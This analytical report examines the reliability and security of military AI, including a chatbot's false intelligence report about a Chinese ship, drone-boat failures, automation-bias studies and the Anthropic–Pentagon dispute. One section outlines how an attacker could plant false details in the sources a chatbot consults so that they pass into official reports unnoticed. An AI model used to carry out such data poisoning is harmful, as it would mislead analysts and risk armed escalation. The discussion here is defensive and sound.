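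No published figures show whether AI makes such errors more common. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. AI makes reports faster to write, so the number of false reports could rise even if their share stayed the same. Some officials also told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce intelligence quickly, which would leave less time to check each report.

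### What an attacker could copy

An attacker might produce the same result without access to a commander's screen by planting a false detail in the shipping records or public sources that the chatbot consulted (live-data corruption). The analyst, relying on the chatbot, would then include the false detail in an official report. An attacker could also choose the ship whose boarding would cause the most trouble, whereas a chance error could concern any ship.

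The check that stopped the boarding might also fail against an attacker. Officials caught the error by comparing the chatbot's conclusion with the intelligence behind it. If someone had falsified the manifest, the two would have matched, and officials would have had to ask where the manifest came from to catch the error.

The attacker would still have to guess which sources the chatbot would use, and the false detail might conflict with other information. The incident is good evidence that an unchecked AI answer can get as far as an armed operation, but little evidence of how easily an outsider could plant a false one.

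### Accuracy outside the test conditions

A model can also fail because of distribution shift, when its inputs differ from the data it was trained on. Engineers trained an experimental US Air Force target recognition program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then gave it data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but gave its answers with 90 per cent confidence, Defense One reported in December 2021.

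The high confidence is more dangerous than the wrong label itself. In familiar conditions, engineers can check how often labels with a confidence score of 0.9 are right. In unfamiliar conditions, labels with that score can be right less often, but the operator still sees 0.9 on the screen.

In 2024, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Bloomberg reported at the time that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. The models have probably improved since, because the developers have had two more years and images from a war to work with, but outsiders cannot tell by how much or in what weather.

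In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar reported that AI guidance in the last part of a drone's flight raised the share of successful strikes in Ukraine from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A person usually picks the target in these attacks, so the figures measure how well the software follows an object, not how often it recognises one correctly. They still show that AI can be useful in combat even when its recognition is unreliable.

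### Lost connections

Much of the gain in Ukraine comes from keeping a drone on course after jamming cuts off its pilot. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports Anduril's statement that electronic warfare early in the conflict left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent. Anduril's own Altius and Ghost drones also struggled, and the company redesigned the Ghost.

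When a decision-support system loses its connection, the failure can be hard to notice because the map may keep showing the last known position of every vehicle. A truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour will have moved 5 kilometres after ten minutes, but on the map it will appear to have stopped. An AI tool that recommends routes or targets from that map will use the old positions unless its designers made it check how old the data is.

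### The drone boats that stopped

Ordinary software faults can disable many machines at once. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, rejected their inputs and automatically idled. More than a dozen idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The drifting boats were a hazard to other vessels, and crews worked overnight until 9 a.m. to tow them to shore, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*.

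The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software's configuration immediately.

Anduril answered this and other stories with a blog post admitting that "we do fail … a lot". It said a software fault had forced crews to tow several boats, and that engineers had fixed it before testing resumed. Anduril considers large trials the right place to find such faults, because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. It also said it runs thousands of tests each year. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that the bad publicity was "what happens when you disrupt an industry".

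Anduril is right that it is better to find a fault in a trial than in a war. But the number of tests does not give a failure rate, because a bench test of a part is very different from a launch of 30 boats. Anduril's reply, as Chomsky summarises it, also leaves out the sailors' complaint about what the company had told them.

During another Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the problem, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, based on reporting by Reuters, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between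 the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. These boats came from other companies, so Anduril is not alone in having difficulty integrating such systems. *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that GAO has since called on the Navy to improve how it develops autonomous systems.

Commanders often count on large numbers to make up for the unreliability of cheap drones. That works if the drones fail independently. If each of 30 drone boats had a separate 5 per cent chance of stalling, a dozen or more would stall together about once in 100 million launches. If that many do stall together, the failures almost certainly share a cause, such as the same software or the same bad settings.

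Stopping is often a sensible response to a fault, since an idling boat is less dangerous in a harbour than one that keeps going at full speed. Under fire it is a poor response, because an enemy who learned which inputs made the boats idle could stop the whole group without sinking any.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

A detector that works as designed can still produce mostly false alerts if its targets are rare. Suppose drones photograph 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. The detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. It gives about 47 true alerts and 199 false ones, so only 19 per cent of its alerts are right.

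The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of vehicles that are launchers (0.005), s is the share of launchers that the detector finds (0.95), and f is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags (0.02). Because π is so small, false alerts from the 9,950 harmless vehicles far outnumber the true ones. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

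| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 199 | 19% |
| Concealment halves detection | 24 | 199 | 11% |
| The enemy adds 50 convincing decoys | 47 | 246 | 16% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.2% | 47 | 20 | 70% |
| Half of the vehicles are launchers | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

The last row shows how a detector can do very well in a test but disappoint in use. Test collections often contain many launchers, because engineers need enough examples to measure detection. An officer who hears that 98 per cent of alerts were right in the test will trust the system far too much in a region where one vehicle in 200 is a launcher.

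Even if the detector found every launcher, the share of correct alerts would rise only to 20 per cent. Cutting false alarms raises that share much more, but usually means missing more launchers.

When concealment halves detection, 26 of the 50 launchers never appear as alerts, so an analyst who reviews only alerts cannot find them.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

The 199 false alerts matter less if analysts reject them. An analyst who passed 90 per cent of the true alerts and rejected 95 per cent of the false ones would send on about 43 launchers and 10 mistakes, so 81 per cent of the reported targets would be real. But if months of working with the software made the analyst more trusting, and they rejected only half of the false alerts, just 30 per cent of the reported targets would be real. The value of human review therefore depends heavily on how strong automation bias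 is.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people catch a computer aid's errors in a simulated flying task, described in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges, and some students also had a computer aid that announced important events and was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, while those working without an aid noticed the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users took that action about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted the aid and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

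Professional training does not remove the problem. In a related 1998 study, airline pilots in a simulator shut down a healthy engine because of an automated fire warning, although the other instruments looked normal.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to a military one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire from a simulated drone. After each first answer, a robot gave a randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed, most people changed their minds. Participants' first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, and the random advice reduced that to about half.

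The experiment made it hard for participants to judge the robot's opinion, because they had only a fading memory to check it against. An analyst who can reopen the photograph is in a better position. In the ship incident, officials went back to the original intelligence and found the error.

Experience with AI also seems to affect how much people rely on it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more.

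If soldiers behave in the same way, a short introductory course could make matters worse by leading sceptics to trust AI. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. This is the sources' impression, and any such tendency could come from inexperience with intelligence work as easily as from familiarity with AI.

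None of these experiments used fully trained military staff with a system they had worked with for months, and nobody was in danger. Real stakes might make people more careful, while tiredness and time pressure would probably make them less careful. The studies are strong evidence that the bias exists across quite different tasks, but they don't measure how often a Maven operator would approve a false target.

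### Attack or malfunction

When an error comes to light, the commander still has to decide what to do with the rest of the system. Restarting one program may be enough after an ordinary fault, but after an attack, anything the intruder could have touched is suspect, and restarting might restore the same false data. The two can look identical from the command post. If a dozen boats stop together, the cause could be a bad setting or a hostile command.

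Engineers can often tell the difference later from logs and recovered equipment, but they may not get the chance in battle, sometimes because the enemy gets the equipment first. In September 2026 Iran announced that it had captured an American underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The drone, an older Anduril Dive-LD, was already "dead in the water" when the Iranians took it, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*.

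A commander who blames sabotage for every fault will keep switching off useful systems, and an enemy could encourage this with a few harmless but visible intrusions. But treating every fault as a bug will leave a real intruder in place. Access limits and logging, like those the Army has been adding to NGC2, make it easier to tell sabotage from a bug because they narrow down what an intruder could have changed.

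### The cost of checking

The military adopted these tools largely to save time, but checking their output uses up some of the time saved. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 20 hours to check the 246 alerts in the launcher example. Looking at all 10,000 photographs for ten seconds each would take 28 hours, so the detector would save only about a quarter of the time. At one minute per alert, checking would take about four hours, and the detector would save most of the time. A system that speeds up checking by showing the analyst the original image and the reasons for an alert may therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate detector.

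Errors also waste more resources when people catch them late. In the ship incident, someone could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest before the report went out, probably in minutes. No one did so until the military already had aircraft in the air.

### Losing the skill to work without AI

People who rely on a tool can get worse at the job. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors use AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. A few months afterwards, the same doctors found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI.

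The study was not a controlled experiment, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop. But drone analysts do similar work, searching moving images for small, irregular objects. If their skills fade in the same way, the 84 per cent human accuracy reported in 2024 may overstate how well analysts would do if their software failed in a future war. The loss of skill could also weaken their review of the software while it works, since an analyst who can no longer recognise a launcher without help would find it hard to judge when to overrule a detector.

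### False warnings in a crisis

A false warning is most dangerous when both sides already expect an attack and have little time to decide. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

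Petrov was in effect reasoning from base rates. A surprise nuclear attack is so unlikely on any given night that even a very good sensor will produce more false warnings than true ones. This supports Saltini's view that AI should be kept out of critical nuclear functions, at least where nobody would have time to reason about its output as Petrov did.

Modern systems could cause trouble at much lower levels. If a bad software update stopped a navy's drones near an enemy coast, the navy might conclude that the enemy had disabled them and retaliate. The enemy would see this as an unprovoked attack. If the United States had boarded the Chinese ship and found ordinary cargo, it could have explained that the boarding resulted from a chatbot error, but Beijing would have had little reason to believe it.

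Repeated false warnings can also lead people to ignore real ones. A staff that has seen 199 false launcher alerts may be slow to act on a true one. An enemy could exploit this by using decoys to trigger false alerts for weeks before moving the real launchers.

### Working without the system

Every army that uses AI needs a way to keep operating when the AI fails or commanders stop trusting it. The simplest fallbacks are older methods, such as the maps on whiteboards that soldiers used in the 2026 trial of NGC2. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could interfere with satellite positioning.

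Attackers can't hack a whiteboard over a network, but someone has to update it by hand, usually from radio messages, so it shows fewer units and quickly goes out of date when they move. It suits a headquarters that needs a rough picture for an hour better than one trying to coordinate artillery and drones across a division.

A whiteboard can also help reveal an error if staff update it from the units' own radio reports. If the board has a company on one side of a river and the screen has it on the other, someone will ask why. Copying positions from the screen to the board would be quicker but would remove this benefit.

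Armies do not always have to give up the whole system. They could return to the previous version of a model, or switch off target recommendations and keep the map. A remote pilot could take back control of a drone boat if the link still worked. Commanders need to decide in advance what would trigger each step, because during a battle they will always find a reason to trust the system a little longer. Staff also need regular practice working without AI.

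### When human review works

Human review works best when the reviewer can see evidence the machine did not produce. The officials who stopped the boarding had the original intelligence, time to decide because a cargo ship moves slowly, and the authority to call off the operation. An operator who has a few seconds to approve a coloured box on a screen has only the formal power to say no.

Review remains weak against omissions, and a second AI tool that reformats the first one's answer does not count as review at all.

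A person can find an error and still not prevent the harm. A US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Years earlier, an analyst had recorded in a digital tool that the former naval site was now a school, but nobody had linked that tool to the main target database, according to Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, which cites a Bloomberg report on Pentagon investigations. In that account, the failure was the missing link, and a more attentive officer at the end of the chain would not necessarily have known there was anything to look for.

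One person familiar with current policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces, according to the Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. CNN's sources also said that different parts of the military use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Rules that require human judgement do not specify what the person should look at or for how long.

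The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, by three former intelligence practitioners, suggests treating a chatbot like a human informant. It describes informants whose fluent reports checked out for months before it emerged that they had been filling gaps with guesses. It recommends finding out where a source tends to be wrong and continuing to test it after it has earned trust. This advice is sensible but limited, because an intelligence officer handles a few informants and gets to know them, whereas an analyst may receive hundreds of AI answers a day from a model that changes every month.

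For work on that scale, an army could measure how well reviewers catch errors by mixing known errors into the stream. Suppose a unit added 200 false alerts over a month, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from acting on those that reviewers approved. If the reviewers rejected 120, the estimated catch rate would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 53 to 67 per cent. A commander could use that figure to decide whether to slow the system down, add a second reviewer or restrict it to uses where errors can be undone.

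## Have security fears delayed the use of AI in combat?

Writers on military AI often say that its weaknesses limit its use. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry or its weapons research agency, write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that problems with explainability, security and robustness still limit AI's use in the most critical military work. But they also note that the US military has used Claude, through Maven, to analyse intelligence and rank targets in real operations.

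Both statements can be true if cautious militaries limit what AI may decide but still use it in the war. Official declarations can't settle the question, because generals have reason to sound careful however their forces use the software, so its actual use in combat is better evidence.

### Targeting in the war with Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours it used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Arms Control Today's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which is about 340 a day. These totals don't show how many targets the software found before a person did, or how many were correctly chosen.

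Besides sorting images, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to press reports summarised by The Decoder. It also recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past results against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools sifted "vast amounts of data in seconds", GZERO Media reported.

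The Pentagon says it leaves targeting decisions to people. An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Software could propose hundreds of targets and still fit that description, provided "select" means final approval. The statement does not cover how long a person spends on each target.

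In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new text says that humans currently initiate each action, but that in future AI will initiate actions while humans monitor it. It says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Joint Staff said the revision had taken several years, so the war may have had little influence on it. Even so, nothing in it suggests that the military wanted to slow its adoption of AI.

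### Decision support in other countries

Bresnick and Probasco write that Russia, China and Israel are adopting advanced decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Iran's case weakens the idea that fear of insecure software keeps armies from using AI, since Iran could hardly have vetted a foreign company's model.

After the United States, Israel has the best-documented use of AI in combat. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped analysts cross-check information.

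China is harder to judge. Bresnick, writing for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, expects AI to supplement China's existing way of fighting for now, not replace it. The obstacles he names are dependence on foreign chips, doubts about whether the armed forces have enough skilled staff, and a centralised command that may not suit decision-support software. He does not list security, although the Chinese experts in his earlier study worried about it a good deal. Security fears may therefore not be the main limit on how quickly China adopts military AI.

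NATO members have adopted cautious wording on military AI but have still bought the software. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for its operations headquarters and said the purchase had taken only six months. Poland has since signed its own contract. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as such tools become normal, armies may give up human consideration for speed.

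### Drones that finish the attack themselves

In Ukraine, the threat of jamming has led both sides to use more AI. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which is one reason both sides have let software control the last part of the flight.

Usually, a person must choose the target first. That restriction is partly technical and could weaken as target recognition improves. Public sources do not show how often either side already lets a drone search for and attack a target on its own.

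### Weapons that choose their own targets

US Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, governs autonomy in weapons and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. The original text listed enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

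The directive permits such weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many new designs before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent case. Some defences are exempt, including the automatic guns that have protected ships against incoming missiles for decades. Breaking Defense reported that a revision in January 2023 added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

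In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. That claim is stronger than the directive's text, because "appropriate" judgement can mean a commander's decision to launch a weapon that later finds its own target. The definition also covers the weapon but not the software that proposes targets to a person, so Maven could become much more influential without needing a review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions.

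President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have been published by early December. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to require human judgement by law.

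*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate Armed Services Committee bill that would do some of this. The bill would write the existing reviews into law and require a way for operators to intervene, a manual fallback and records of how a system chose its targets. The Pentagon's test office would have to ensure that systems work "against adaptive adversaries", although the department's budget request would cut that office's money by two-thirds. The bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supporters evidently see safeguards and adoption as compatible.

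A vote to open Senate debate on the bill failed in July, and the bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes a final version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Its provisions on autonomy could well return, because Jack Reed, who helped write them, is in line to chair the committee in the next Congress.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is pushing ahead with autonomous warfare. In September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to set up a four-star command for it by October 2027. The Army's acting secretary then ordered the Army to speed up its fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and missiles, by fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October the project's leaders wrote that they would decide which systems to expand based on competitions,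 exercises and combat performance, but they gave no date for starting operational testing, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

Autonomous weapons are arriving later than software like Maven, but the public record does not show that fear of cyber-attack is the reason. Steering a vehicle across rough ground is harder to engineer than ranking targets on a screen, and a vehicle takes longer to build than software.

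### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest refusal on grounds of reliability came from a supplier, Anthropic, which barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that the restrictions were both in its contract and in safeguards built into the models. The Pentagon wanted to replace the restrictions with permission for any lawful use, as Hegseth's January memorandum required.

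Anthropic called partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But it said today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. It said the Pentagon had not accepted its offer to work together on making the systems more reliable.

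The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, argued that the restrictions could endanger troops by jeopardising critical operations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hegseth's reason was that no contractor should dictate how the military uses its weapons, according to Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Parnell also said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports, so he did not defend the models' reliability for use in such weapons. The two sides mostly disagreed about who should decide when the models are ready.

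The Pentagon's position has some merit, since a restriction built into a model could block a legitimate order in an unforeseen emergency. But the department can judge readiness well only if it tests for it, and its capacity to test has shrunk.

Parnell gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, or lose its business with the department and be labelled a supply-chain risk. Officials had also said they might use government powers to force the company to hand over its technology. In effect, they were threatening to treat Claude as both a security risk and a technology the military could not do without. Anthropic refused, and the war began the next day. The military went on using Claude in Maven despite the Pentagon's ban on the company, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. Anthropic sued.

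Under Secretary Emil Michael said Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic said the protections it wanted were narrow and did not affect any existing use of Claude. If so, the dispute delayed no weapon, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers for any it wanted later. The June memorandum also makes it riskier for a company to refuse such terms. It directs agencies to end contracts with firms that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

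### Nuclear command

Restraint in using AI is strongest over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, but Russia did not join that agreement or the 2022 commitments.

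The American promise also covers the information that reaches the president, so it applies to early warning, where a false alarm like the one Petrov faced would begin. The agreement with China covers only the decision. Neither is a treaty or provides for inspection, and a later government could drop either without a vote.

The Senate bill would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The first bill alone would therefore allow an AI system to shape nearly everything a president saw.

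These commitments don't seem to be based on any security test. Leaders have excluded AI because a single mistake would be intolerable, and they would probably exclude it even if it proved very hard to hack. The exclusion also isn't a delay, because no government has publicly said it wants to use AI this way.

| Function | Use by late 2026 | Main restriction | Delay from security fears |
|---|---|---|---|
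| Sorting intelligence | Routine, including in war | Approval for each network | Some, mostly through general software rules |
| Proposing targets | Large-scale US use against Iran; reported Israeli use in Gaza | A person approves the strike | Little visible |
| Guiding drones | Ukraine and Russia | A person usually picks the target | None visible; jamming encouraged use |
| Selecting and attacking targets alone | Established in missile defence; other use poorly documented | US senior review, with exemptions and waivers | Possible, but the reviews are secret |
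| Deciding on nuclear use | None publicly known | Political promises of human control | Excluded, not delayed |

### What else slows armies down

Courtney (2026) found in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that US security approvals, known as authorizations to operate, routinely take three to six months or longer, while Hegseth's target for new models is 30 days. For the Army, disconnected devices in the field also need their own assessment, because approval for an office network does not cover them.

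Waiting for an authorization to operate is a delay caused by security, but it is weak evidence of fear about AI, because ordinary logistics programs need one too. Showing that AI's particular weaknesses cause delay would require evidence that AI takes longer to approve than comparable conventional software, or fails approval more often.

Other delays come from data and testing. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, notes that the services label data differently, so one service may find it hard to retrain or check a model that another has trained. Each service also sets its own standard of proof. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model that predicts engine faults, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results.

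Budget problems can delay AI programs regardless of how well the systems work. The Pentagon has been operating under a stopgap funding law that expires on 11 December and generally prevents programs planned for fiscal 2027 from starting. A new AI program due to begin on 1 October would have been delayed ten weeks, even with perfect security. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee also criticizes slow procurement, and training and doctrine that absorb the lessons of recent wars slowly and incompletely.

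In a September order on anti-drone weapons, which covers equipment with and without AI, Hegseth identified four barriers to fielding them: authorizations to operate, permission to use radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. Only the authorizations are chiefly about cyber security. Hegseth wants to cut the time they take from months to days or weeks for systems that have passed their tests, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials must issue interim approvals where testing points to a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

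Distrust among users is a further cause of delay, and it could reflect security fears. According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI was meant to speed up adoption by overcoming "uncertainty and hesitancy". Nobody has published a measure of that hesitancy, or of how much of it concerns hacking rather than mistakes.

### When a warning changed something

A few warnings did stop or postpone a system. In September 2023 the US Space Force temporarily barred its staff from using web-based AI chatbots on government computers over data security concerns. After the drone-boat accidents off California in 2025, Reuters reported that the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. Neither decision removed AI from combat, since the chatbot ban affected office work and the boats were still in testing.

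More often, a security finding leads to limits on how people may use the technology. Rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 let Pentagon programmers use AI but treat the code it writes as unverified. A person must approve any change that affects security or safety, and developers may put non-public information only into AI tools that run on the department's own systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules are a sensible response to a known weakness, though they slow development somewhat.

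Militaries have also gone ahead with AI systems despite serious warnings. The US Army fixed faults in NGC2 while continuing its rollout. Maven spread although it recognised objects less accurately than human analysts did in 2024. +972's sources said that the Israeli army knew from a check of several hundred cases that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that officers often spent around 20 seconds on a name. If that error rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people on it were marked by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

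The order of events in Washington also suggests that security fears have not delayed the use of AI in combat. A law signed in December 2025 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on AI security, covering threats such as prompt injection and tampering with models. By the deadline in mid-June, the military had already used Maven to help strike thousands of targets.

These cases come from public reporting, which is more likely to cover systems that exist than projects that were abandoned. An army that rejected a target detector because a red team fooled it would have good reason to hide the result from its enemies. The record therefore probably understates how often security concerns stop projects early. It is more reliable for systems that have reached the field, which have rarely been withdrawn because of security findings.

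Current evidence suggests that caution has mainly taken the form of limits on what AI may decide. These limits are strictest for nuclear weapons and loosest for targeting, where a person must approve a strike but no public rule specifies how much checking that requires. Some of the caution in targeting may be stated but not practised. The use of AI in combat has been delayed, but most of the documented causes would remain even if nobody could hack or deceive the software.

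### Records that would settle it

The most useful record would be a log of reviews under Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop (2023) found the Pentagon unwilling to discuss which autonomous weapons had gone through them. The department could, without naming any weapon, publish how many designs officials reviewed, approved, sent back or rejected each year, and whether the reason was security, reliability, law or something else. The claim that security fears cause delay would look much stronger if officials had sent back, say, 15 of 40 designs because of successful attacks in testing, and weak if every design had passed or received a waiver.

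The department should record the dates of each approval stage, because the total time doesn't show how much of a delay comes from security work. If a model waits 100 days in a queue, testers examine it for 20, and engineers spend 30 fixing the problems the testers found, only 50 of the 150 days come from checking and repairing the system. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue without lowering the standard. The department should also compare these times with those for conventional software on the same networks, and record which requirements the Barrier Removal Board waived.

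The Senate bill's proposed store of failures and near misses would help for systems already in use, provided each entry also recorded what the unit did next. It should include the false report about the Chinese ship and note whether the command withdrew the chatbot, restricted it or changed nothing.

None of these records would include a project that an officer never proposed for fear it could be hacked. Researchers could use an anonymous survey to ask commanders and program managers about such projects, and about cases in which someone doubted a system's security but fielded it anyway.
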